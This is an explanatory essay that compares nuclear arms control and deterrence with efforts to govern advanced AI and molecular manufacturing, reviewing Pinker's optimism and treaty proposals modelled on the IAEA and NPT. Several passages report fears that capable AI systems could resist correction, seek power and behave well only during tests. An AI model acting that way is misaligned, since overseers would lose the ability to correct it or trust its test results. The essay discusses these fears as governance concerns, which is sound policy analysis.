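# Nuclear Arms Control as a Model for Managing AI and Nanotechnology Risk

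## The basic ideas behind nuclear arms control and deterrence

In nuclear arms control, hostile states limit the nuclear weapons they hold, test, deploy or might use. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, the world's arsenals passed 60,000 warheads in 1986 and fell below 20,000 in the 2010s. Some writers see that decline as a sign that humanity can also manage newer technologies that could do enormous harm, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular manufacturing, a proposed form of nanotechnology. Others think the comparison is misleading. Both groups rely on ideas that strategists developed between 1945 and the early 1960s, and much of the disagreement comes from using those ideas imprecisely.

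### Warheads and delivery systems

In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *A Starter Glossary of Nuclear Terms*, a nuclear weapon consists of a warhead, which explodes through a nuclear reaction, and a delivery system, such as a missile, submarine or bomber. The US Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) further divides the delivery system into a platform (the submarine) and a vehicle (the missile that the submarine fires). A government may own many warheads that it cannot use quickly. Whether a weapon would survive a surprise attack depends mostly on how its owner bases and delivers it. A bomber parked on a known runway is an easy target, while a submarine at sea is very hard to find.

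Strategic weapons are long-range weapons meant for targets far from any battlefield, such as an enemy's arms industry, cities or nuclear bases. Since the early 1960s, the United States has kept a "triad" of land-based intercontinental missiles, missiles on submarines, and bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A missile counts as intercontinental if it can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, according to the campaign group Back From The Brink (2025).

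Short-range weapons, also called tactical or nonstrategic, generally carry smaller warheads for use against troops and military facilities. They have included nuclear mines and artillery shells. At the end of the 1980s each superpower still had thousands of them deployed, and they threatened nearby countries, but negotiators paid them less attention than strategic weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2020) suggests this may be because they did not directly threaten the continental United States.

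### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. In 1945 many experts doubted that it could work with nuclear weapons. Cities were easy to destroy and nobody knew how to defend them, so two nuclear enemies seemed like two machine-gunners in a small room, where whoever fired first would win. The Nuclear Policy 101 course lecture *Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) traces this view to a movement of scientists from the wartime bomb project, who concluded that states would have to surrender much of their sovereignty to an international nuclear authority.

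Bernard Brodie, then an analyst at Yale, accepted the premises about cities but rejected the conclusion. He argued that if an aggressor had to fear retaliation in kind, even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the losses. He therefore thought the first task of American security was to guarantee that the country could strike back.

The hard part of deterrence is guaranteeing retaliation. In 1940 and 1941 the United States moved its Pacific battle fleet to Pearl Harbor and sent its best bombers to Clark Field in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. The bombers were parked wing tip to wing tip so they could take off quickly. Both forces were poorly protected and within Japan's reach, and Japan attacked them first. Nuclear Policy 101 concludes that a vulnerable deterrent can invite the attack it was supposed to prevent.

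Imagine two hostile states, A and B, each with enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. All of these weapons sit in the open at known bases, so whichever side strikes first can hope to destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation. A's leaders may not want war, but they know that B's leaders are also tempted to strike first and also fear being struck. In a crisis, either side could lose everything by waiting. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a gunfight in the Old West, in which each man can kill the other and each can plead self-defence for shooting first.

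If each side keeps enough of its weapons where the other cannot destroy them, for instance on submarines, A can still devastate B, but B will devastate A in return. Striking first no longer protects A, so A has little reason to do it, and B has less reason to fear that A will. Both sides can also wait when radar shows what may be a false alarm. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that the balance between two nuclear powers is stable only when both have this capability, and that equal numbers of weapons are not enough.

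Schelling also worked the problem through with numbers. Let each side value continued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a war that both start at once at 0, and being the victim of a surprise attack at −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, so two governments that understand each other will hold their fire. But suppose A's leaders see some probability *P* that B will attack anyway, through a mistake, an irrational decision or a concealed preference for war. The choice then looks like this:

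- Waiting is worth (1 − *P*) × 1 + *P* × (−0.5).
- Attacking first is worth (1 − *P*) × 0.5 + *P* × 0.

At *P* = 0.2, waiting is better, by 0.7 to 0.4. At *P* = 0.6, attacking is better, by 0.2 to 0.1, even though A would much rather have peace. The two choices are equal at *P* = 0.5. More generally, if a successful surprise is worth *h* and suffering one is worth −*h*, waiting is better only while *P* is below 1 − *h*. If a first strike would all but disarm the rival, so that *h* is 0.9, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough to start a war that neither side wants. With secure forces on both sides, *h* might be 0.1, and peace would survive almost any suspicion below 90 per cent. Nobody can measure these values for real governments, but the example shows that peace can survive more distrust when a first strike would achieve less.

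In this version of the model, calculating leaders both hold back unless the danger on one side passes the threshold, in which case both attack without a gradual build-up of fear. Fear can spiral gradually if nervousness, rather than calculation, makes each side likelier to shoot. Schelling also derived a gradual spiral for calculating leaders who rely on imperfect warning systems. The more a side fears attack, the readier it tends to be to act on an ambiguous alarm. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives the other side reason to act on weaker warnings too. Depending on the numbers, the process may settle down or keep escalating.

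In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a force able to retaliate after a nuclear attack was harder to build than most people supposed. One commentator had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance that one of those bombers would survive the opening attack at about one in a million, even if the ten were dispersed and well sheltered. Besides surviving, the force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Matching the rival's arsenal weapon for weapon does not ensure that a force can meet any of these requirements.

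The size of each side's arsenal still matters, and larger arsenals can make deterrence more stable. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200, the attacker must fire just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. A successful first strike is therefore almost possible when both sides have 200 missiles, but far out of reach when both have 800. The arithmetic would change if one missile could destroy several others, or if the missiles were at sea. Even so, a cut in warheads can make a first strike more tempting if the remaining weapons are easy to hit.

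### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each of two states can destroy the other even after being struck first. Deterrence is the effect this condition should have on their leaders. Under MAD, each population stays exposed, and the means of retaliation need protection. Schelling wrote that the immediate object of measures against surprise attack was "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". Defenses around a country's cities can therefore look threatening to its rival, because a government that expects to block a retaliation weakened by its own first strike has less to fear from attacking.

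Neither superpower fully accepted this logic. Each wanted a secure force but also aimed weapons at the other's. *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* (Miller and Arbatov, 2021) points out that every new weapon on one side therefore became a new target for the other, which helped to increase the size of both arsenals.

There was also a respectable argument against leaving the rival's forces secure. If all-out war is suicidal for both sides, a threat to start one over a limited attack on an ally becomes hard to believe. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, answers that limited fighting can get out of hand, so the threat keeps some force even when neither side would deliberately choose all-out war. But Jervis also notes that in deterrence theory, wars begin when an aggressor takes advantage of a state that looks weak, while in arms control theory, they begin when a state's preparations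 frighten a rival that had no plan to attack. The remedies often conflict, and a government may not know which kind of rival it has.

It is also hard to show that deterrence has worked. There is better evidence of its failures than of its successes, because when a war does not happen, perhaps nobody meant to start one.

### What arms control is for

Arms control, as its founders defined it, means limits that rivals agree to or reciprocate on weapons and their testing, deployment or use, in order to lower the chance, damage or cost of war. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, quotes their three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of war if it comes. In practice, the first aim came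 to overshadow the other two.

Cutting the number of weapons is one possible means to these aims rather than an aim itself. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) left open whether enemies should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms, different arms or new arrangements for the arms they already had. A secure force may well cost more than a vulnerable one. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), the United States and the Soviet Union sought only to slow and eventually halt the growth of their arsenals in their first strategic arms talks; reductions were not yet a serious aim.

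The aims can also conflict. Smaller arsenals should do less damage if war comes, but leaders who fear war less may be more willing to risk it. Scouras (2019) argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that risk combines likelihood with consequences, and that a measure that lowers one may raise the other. A reduction in warheads therefore does not by itself show that nuclear danger has fallen.

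Schelling argued that enemies can cooperate because they have interests in common, and he thought that open distrust might even help. Both sides lose from a false alarm that ends in war, or from weapons that give an advantage to whoever shoots first. Each may be willing to give up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack if the other does the same. They don't strictly need a signed treaty. When Schelling wrote, the nuclear powers had stopped test explosions for some time without a formal agreement, each apparently expecting the others to resume if it did.

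A weakness of this approach, which Schelling acknowledged, is that whether a limit helps depends on detailed technical judgements, and these go out of date. A reconnaissance satellite may warn a defender or guide an attacker. Negotiators might ban an accurate guidance system because it makes a first strike easier, then learn later that mobile missiles, which are hard to destroy, needed it.

### Nonproliferation and disarmament

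Nonproliferation means preventing more states or groups from obtaining a weapon. It does not in itself require anything of those that already have one. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing the weapons. Its advocates usually regard armaments as a cause of war in their own right, whereas the founders of arms control were willing to keep any weapons that made war less likely. Larsen reports that some had regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. The categories overlap. A treaty that cuts two rivals' arsenals is both arms control and partial disarmament, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, includes commitments on both disarmament and nonproliferation.

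Success in reducing arsenals, preventing proliferation or achieving disarmament does not guarantee success in the others. Arsenals have shrunk enormously since 1986, yet nine states now have nuclear weapons, and Our World in Data notes that the number has never been higher. Nonproliferation has a better record than that figure suggests, because more than a dozen states were considering or pursuing the bomb in the late 1970s and almost all of them stopped. Only one state, South Africa, has disarmed completely.

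### Kinds of catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm, which need not be existential. Scouras classes nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, seeing no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth, although a war could kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries. Earlier fears of extinction, from a burning atmosphere to worldwide fallout, did not hold up, and Scouras judges that few scientists expect extinction from nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. The argument does not settle whether civilisation would recover, and a permanent collapse would also count as existential.

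People fear that advanced AI could be misused, for example by an attacker who uses it to design a pathogen or disable essential computer networks. They also fear that it could lead to war, either because automated forces escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it or because one state attacks a rival that is about to pull ahead in AI. Finally, they fear losing control of very capable systems, which might pursue goals that nobody intended and resist correction.

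Molecular manufacturing would build products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines. The main fear is that whoever had it could produce powerful new weapons quickly, cheaply and in secret, and upset the military balance before others could respond. An older fear is that self-copying machines could spread and consume the biosphere as raw material.

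## The case that nuclear danger was reduced and new dangers can be too

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though the international authority that the atomic scientists wanted never came into being. Some optimists about technology see a precedent in this. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Between 1986 and 2018 the number of usable nuclear warheads in the world fell by about 86 per cent.
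2. Arms control and deterrence did much to cause that fall, and they kept the peace between the nuclear powers.
3. The danger from nuclear weapons therefore fell.
4. Advanced AI and nanotechnology resemble nuclear weapons in the ways that matter for controlling them.
5. So people can manage the dangers of AI and nanotechnology too.

These five steps combine claims from several writers. Most of the material comes from Marian Tupy, editor of the website HumanProgress, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, but neither presents all five.

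Nuclear arms reductions are good evidence that rivals can restrain themselves over a powerful technology. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals with no government above them, and each had military reasons to want more warheads. Yet Washington and Moscow gave up most of the warheads they had built.

### The fall in warheads

HumanProgress puts the world's arsenals at 64,449 warheads in 1986 and 9,305 in 2018. Our World in Data's *Estimated nuclear warhead stockpiles, 1945 to 2023* explains that such counts cover warheads assigned to military forces and exclude retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The Soviet Union held 40,159 of the 1986 total and the United States 23,317, together more than 98 per cent, so the fall is mostly the result of what those two governments did. Meanwhile, the number of nuclear powers grew as India, Pakistan and North Korea joined.

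HumanProgress names four causes of the fall. The end of the ideological conflict between the superpowers explains much of it, and arms limitation treaties contributed too. Nuclear weapons are also expensive. The United States spent an estimated $11.6 trillion (in 2018 dollars) on its arsenal between 1940 and 2005, or roughly $175 billion a year. Finally, governments realised that they needed relatively few weapons to deter their enemies.

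This gives premise 2 less support than it needs. The end of the Cold War was a political upheaval, and if it caused most of the fall in warheads, that fall is mainly evidence of what happens when a rivalry ends. The argument about AI needs evidence of restraint while a rivalry continues. The list mentions deterrence only as the reason a small arsenal is enough.

Writers for the site have also drawn the inference in premise 3. Tupy published *World Getting Safer, No Daily Threat of Armageddon* on HumanProgress in February 2016, and a year later Chelsea Follett argued there that nuclear apocalypse was probably further off than the Doomsday Clock implied. But in 2022 the site carried *The Man Who Prevented a Nuclear War*, a video about the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov. If his decision prevented a war, the peace was not due entirely to arms control and deterrence.

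### Pinker's version

Pinker offers broader evidence in *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He writes that the world has cut its nuclear stockpiles by 85 per cent, "with more reductions to come". Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since the Second World War, only North Korea still tests them, and proliferation "has frozen". Nuclear terrorism has never happened, despite forty years of expert predictions. Pinker concludes that the nuclear problem is solvable but not yet solved, and he acknowledges that nine countries still have more than 10,000 weapons between them. Since he wrote, the further reductions he expected have not happened, and the number of usable weapons has risen slightly.

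In an essay he adapted from the book for *The Globe and Mail*, Pinker calls nuclear war a real threat that is "nowhere near being solved". He proposes strengthening international institutions, taking nuclear forces off high alert, stabilising deterrence, and making verified cuts that might eventually reach zero. He thinks this will take "enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure, and will". He is hopeful because governments have already dealt with atmospheric nuclear testing and the ozone hole, and because the world survived Stalin and Mao having nuclear weapons.

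Much of the essay is about the harm fear can do. Pinker blames the arms race of the 1960s on fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. George W. Bush's government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq on the grounds that Saddam Hussein might be developing nuclear weapons. Pinker also worries that people who think humanity is doomed will stop trying to save it. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that the future was so grim that people had to focus on themselves and their loved ones.

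Chivian (2018), a co-founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, argues that reassurance is the greater danger, because people who do not recognise a threat will never find the means or the will to prevent it. Chivian's short comment is mostly an attack on Pinker's expertise, but this point is fair, and Pinker's survey does not refute it. Gloom and withdrawal were correlated among the respondents, but the survey does not show that gloom caused the withdrawal, and it provides no evidence about the effects of complacency.

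### Where Pinker disagrees about deterrence

Pinker disputes the part of premise 2 that credits deterrence with keeping the peace. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) he wrote that "the threat of nuclear annihilation deserves little credit for the Long Peace", meaning the absence of war between major powers since 1945. He credited a growing aversion to violence instead. He thought a peace that depended on nuclear threats would be "a fool's paradise", because an accident or a miscommunication could end it. His later call to stabilise deterrence is compatible with this, since someone can doubt that nuclear threats produced the peace and still want deterrence to be as stable as possible while the weapons exist.

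An optimistic article from the Cato Institute takes a similar but stronger view, arguing that nuclear weapons "were not necessary to deter a third world war" and have proved militarily useless.

In *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2015), the strategist Lawrence Freedman argues that Pinker misjudged the evidence in his earlier book. Pinker had pointed out that Britain's nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. But Britain had not tried to deter that invasion, and the Argentine government expected no military response. Freedman thinks the better question is whether nuclear weapons prevented some wars or kept others limited. He suggests that they did in 2002, when India and Pakistan stepped back from a full-scale confrontation as they saw where it might lead.

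Freedman does not think moral restraint is enough on its own either. At the start of the Second World War there were prohibitions on chemical weapons, attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, and only the one on chemical weapons held. But he qualifies his defence of deterrence, writing that the same mixture of technical safeguards and political good sense may not last another seventy years without some kind of disaster.

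Freedman is more convincing about the Falklands, but his position creates a difficulty for the optimists. If fear of retaliation kept the peace, getting rid of the weapons may not have made anyone safer. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) argues that the nuclear standoff must continue because a third world war fought without nuclear weapons might kill more than ninety million people, a figure extrapolated from the first two. Two wars are weak evidence for a forecast, but the worry about removing the deterrent does not depend on that figure.

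The fourth cause on HumanProgress's list offers a way to reconcile premises 2 and 3. If a few secure weapons deter as well as many, governments can cut the surplus and keep the peace, provided that the remaining weapons could survive a first strike.

### From nuclear weapons to AI and nanotechnology

Tupy comes closest to the complete argument in *Steven Pinker Is Unashamed to Be Optimistic and Pro-Human* (2018), a review of *Enlightenment Now* that the Foundation for Economic Education republished. Pinker was on HumanProgress's board at the time. Tupy lists robotics, artificial intelligence, cyberterrorism and deadly superbugs among the challenges ahead, but denies that they threaten humanity's existence. Nuclear war, by contrast, would almost certainly destroy the species in Tupy's view, but the number of warheads worldwide had fallen from 65,000 in 1986 to 10,000 by the time of the review.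 Tupy concludes from this history that humanity can address great challenges "over time".

The argument is that people who could reduce the gravest danger should be able to cope with lesser ones. This would be a good argument if nuclear war were the gravest danger and the new dangers were lesser, but both rankings are doubtful. Scouras, for one, does not expect nuclear war to end the species. Tupy's example of a lesser danger was a virus that might kill tens of thousands of people, and two years later Covid-19 began to kill millions. Tupy also gives no reason for ranking AI so low.

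The words "over time" also matter, because the world's nuclear arsenals grew for about four decades before they began to shrink. A technology that had to be under control within a few years would be a different sort of problem.

Pinker reaches an optimistic view of AI without relying on the nuclear record. In the *Globe and Mail* essay, he compares the fear that AI will wipe out humanity to the panic over the Y2K bug, a flaw in how old programs stored dates. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs before 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, even in countries that had not prepared, and Pinker infers that the threat had always been small.

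He gives two reasons for putting AI in the same class. First, he argues that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Evolution produced both in humans, but engineers can design intelligence without the desire to dominate. Second, he finds the stories about accidental catastrophe absurd. They require humans who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that is a genius but misunderstands elementary instructions.

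People who fear losing control of AI argue that a system might seek power even if it doesn't value power for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal. They also argue that a system could understand what people want but have learned in training to pursue something else. Testing would help, but a developer racing a rival may cut it short, and a capable system might behave well only during tests.

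Some of Pinker's confidence also rested on the AI of the time. In his January 2019 essay *Enlightenment Wars*, he called human-displacing artificial general intelligence "a sci-fi fantasy". He wrote that a translation network could not paraphrase sentences or answer questions about them, and that many experts thought such networks had "hit a wall". Language models built from neural networks now routinely perform both tasks. His suggestion that the technology was too shallow to worry about depended on those limits, though his claim about intelligence and dominance does not.

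If the danger from AI is imaginary, the nuclear record holds no lessons for controlling it. Pinker therefore does not support premise 4, which treats AI as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons.

Premise 4 has even less support for nanotechnology than for AI. Tupy does not mention nanotechnology. Pinker includes "nanobots that will engulf us" in his list of fashionable terrors but does not discuss them further, and in *The Future of Progress* he presents nanotechnology as a source of better solar panels and cleaner water. Anyone who wants to apply the nuclear lesson to molecular manufacturing would therefore have to supply the argument themselves.

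### Torres's criticism and Pinker's reply

Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, attacked Pinker's treatment of these threats in a long critique and in an article for *Salon* in January 2019. Torres accused Pinker of quoting people in support of views they did not hold. Pinker quoted Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", although Zencey believed that an ecological catastrophe was a real prospect. Pinker also took a line about humanity being "screwed" from a *New York Times* review of a book on nuclear weapons and used it to introduce a passage on fatalism in general. He counted the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the experts who were not alarmed about AI, although Russell worries about badly designed systems.

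Pinker replied in an email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that the quotations were "apt sayings" he could just as well have put in his own words, and that he had not attributed any position to the people who coined them. As for Russell, the article in question also says "there are reasons for optimism" and lists five ways to manage the risk. Pinker called the threat from AI "completely hypothetical" and said that nobody would build a machine with a single goal and no safeguards. He did worry about other threats, including nuclear war and climate change.

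The defence works reasonably well for Zencey, since a writer may borrow a good sentence from an opponent. It is less convincing for Russell, because someone who lists ways to prevent a disaster has not dismissed the possibility of one. The same goes for Pinker's remark about safeguards, which assumes that somebody will design them and that they will work.

None of the disputed quotations affects the warhead figures. Torres's broader objection, that violence can decline while the possible scale of a catastrophe grows, does apply to the nuclear argument. Evidence of declining violence is therefore not evidence against larger possible catastrophes. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (2020) makes a similar point about the school of writers that includes Pinker, arguing that they count what happened and leave out what could easily have happened. A population that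 has grown richer and safer every year may also have been running a risk of disaster that no earlier generation faced.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 5 can mean either the weak conclusion that managing AI and nanotechnology is possible or the strong conclusion that people will probably manage them without unusual effort.

One genuine success strongly supports the weak conclusion, so long as the new technologies are similar enough to the old one. The strong conclusion is about odds, which are hard to estimate from a single history. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the probability of eighty years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, it would be about 92 per cent. A tenfold reduction in yearly risk thus makes eighty years without nuclear war only about twice as likely,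 and the same history could easily have occurred at either level of risk.

Pinker defends only the weak conclusion about nuclear weapons. He wrote in *Enlightenment Wars* that how things turn out "depends entirely on what we do now", and he has never suggested that warheads will disappear by themselves. His position on AI is closer to the strong conclusion, because he expects ordinary engineering to supply whatever safeguards are necessary. But he bases that expectation on his view of AI, and the fall in warheads doesn't support it.

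Premise 2 counts against the strong conclusion. If arms control and deterrence reduced the danger, they took great effort, with decades of negotiation and very expensive precautions. If the danger fell mainly because of the Soviet collapse and good luck, the record offers few lessons about how to manage any danger.

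## The case for controlling AI by treaty, as nuclear weapons were

Many writers on AI governance argue that governments got through the nuclear age partly because they worked to build institutions to manage it, and that they should now do the same for advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear record for guidance. Some borrow a mechanism that succeeded, some study one that failed, and others cite the sweeping plans of the 1940s as proof that governments can take such plans seriously.

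The proposals follow three nuclear models. An international body could own the dangerous technology, inspectors could check that states use it only for peaceful purposes, or rival powers could limit what they build.

### International ownership

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world might control atomic energy. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted its plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants did not think inspections would be enough. They proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that turned uranium into bomb material, and would have a monopoly on all atomic work with military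 uses. Governments could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs, though the consultants were wrong to think such a treatment was possible. Under this plan, a national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the system broke down and each government seized the plants on its soil. The authority would also do its own research, including weapons research, so that its staff could recognise new dangers. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied on openness and on cooperation between Washington and Moscow, rather than on immediate punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases and would keep working on them until the authority existed.

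President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch had made the plan tougher and friendlier to business. Private companies would do much of the mining and refining under inspection. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States offered nothing comparable in return.

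Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing bombs within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Americans could not accept early disarmament with so little assurance that others would comply. In December ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

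The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, observed that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before Washington decided whether to continue. Inspectors might also have found targets for a preventive attack, and their presence could have weakened the regime. Soviet officials expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international agency. In any case, Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

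American support was weak too. Many officials expected the country's nuclear monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them diplomatic power. Baruch's team supported international control only on terms that required no substantial American compromise.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet government would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to its survival. Each stage of a gradual handover would also have favoured one side or the other. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine the plan succeeding only if history had been very different, for instance if the two countries had been equally armed.

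Zaidi and Dafoe draw the lesson for AI that radical plans can become official policy when a new technology is spectacular and people already feel that ordinary politics has failed, but that the support may be cynical and short-lived. They also caution that the nuclear case is a single example, which one large shock could have turned out differently. They therefore put more weight on how officials reasoned and behaved than on the final result.

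Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal concept of international control, though they acknowledge that it would reduce states' sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Applied to AI, it would mean that only one international body could train the most dangerous systems. This would end the race between companies and between states. But the body would still have to make its systems safe, and it could lose control of one just as a private laboratory could.

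The old protection against a breakdown would also work less well for AI. A government that seized a data centre might gain a complete copy of the authority's best model, whereas one that seized a uranium plant in 1950 would have gained only that plant.

### Safeguards in exchange for technology

Governments eventually settled for a more modest arrangement. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's history blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from this history that, for superintelligence too, partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly.

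The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) part of a bargain. Five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being. They promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament and not to pass the weapons on. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear work. In return, the treaty recognised their right to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and committed members to sharing it.

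Each of these states declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA, and inspectors check that none of the material goes missing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. States can also accept an additional agreement, introduced in 1997, that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. Member states share intelligence too, which helped the agency investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. The agency cannot shut down a plant or punish anyone, but it can report violations to the UN Security Council.

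Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that no international body had ever had this much control through a voluntary agreement. Finke thinks governments accepted it because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members. It generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, but it has failed in important cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal, and tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions did not stop its programme. In June 2025, the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities rather than rely on inspections to contain the country.

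The NPT also did little about the weapons that already existed. The world's arsenals kept growing for sixteen years after it came into force.

Several AI proposals adapt these arrangements. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating an international AI body similar to the IAEA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and colleagues suggested something similar. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a fuller scheme by the researcher Haydn Belfield, which combines an AI agency modeled on the IAEA, a secure-chip agreement modeled on the NPT, national regulation based on computing power, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to develop frontier AI. These plans depend on methods of checking chips and training that are not yet ready.

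Another proposal would give inspectors more power than the IAEA has. The treaty outlined in *New AI safety treaty paper out* would subject developers to rigorous oversight above a set threshold of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and the developers' security and management, and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) borrows Eisenhower's bargain most directly. As Hatz summarises it, participating states would make three commitments:

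- They would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its risks.
- They would share the benefits of AI widely.
- They would jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as advanced chips, to states that stayed out.

Chips play the role of uranium here, since states that want them would have a reason to join and accept the rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would add norms of use to nonproliferation, so that the states with the most dangerous technology would also accept limits on how they use it.

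How much any of this would help depends on where the danger comes from. A system for stopping the spread of dangerous AI fits the problem well if the main worry is that terrorists or reckless governments will obtain it. But if the main worry is that developers will lose control of their most advanced systems, the danger begins in the leading countries, which correspond to the five states that the NPT allowed to keep their weapons. An AI treaty that copied only the NPT's rules against proliferation would leave those countries free to keep racing. Chips for Peace does better, but each member would regulate its own companies and might be lenient with them if it feared falling behind.

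Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, and others have long made the same complaint about the nuclear system. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their account, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Rival countries could therefore be expected to reject an AI treaty that preserves one country's lead.

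### Limits between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union also restrained each other directly. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) stress that the two countries began doing so while each was still seeking superiority. They stopped interfering with each other's surveillance and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and later limited missile defences and missile launchers. Henry Kissinger had helped negotiate some of those limits as a US official. He and the political scientist Graham Allison wanted Washington and Beijing to look for similar common interests in AI.

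They rejected the most ambitious ideas, which were to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a global authority. They compared these to nuclear proposals that had failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. They also thought AI was moving too fast for negotiations as lengthy as those of the Cold War.

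Their recommendations were fairly modest. President Biden and President Xi should meet privately to compare their assessments of the risks and explain what each was doing about them. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. At home, the United States should set up a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. Formal negotiations would follow, leading to an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA. Such an agency is compatible with their criticism of a global authority, since the IAEA never required the great powers to surrender their weapons.

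Kissinger and Allison did not propose limits on training or chips, or a penalty for cheating. Their plan might prevent a misunderstanding between the two governments, but it would not by itself stop either from building anything.

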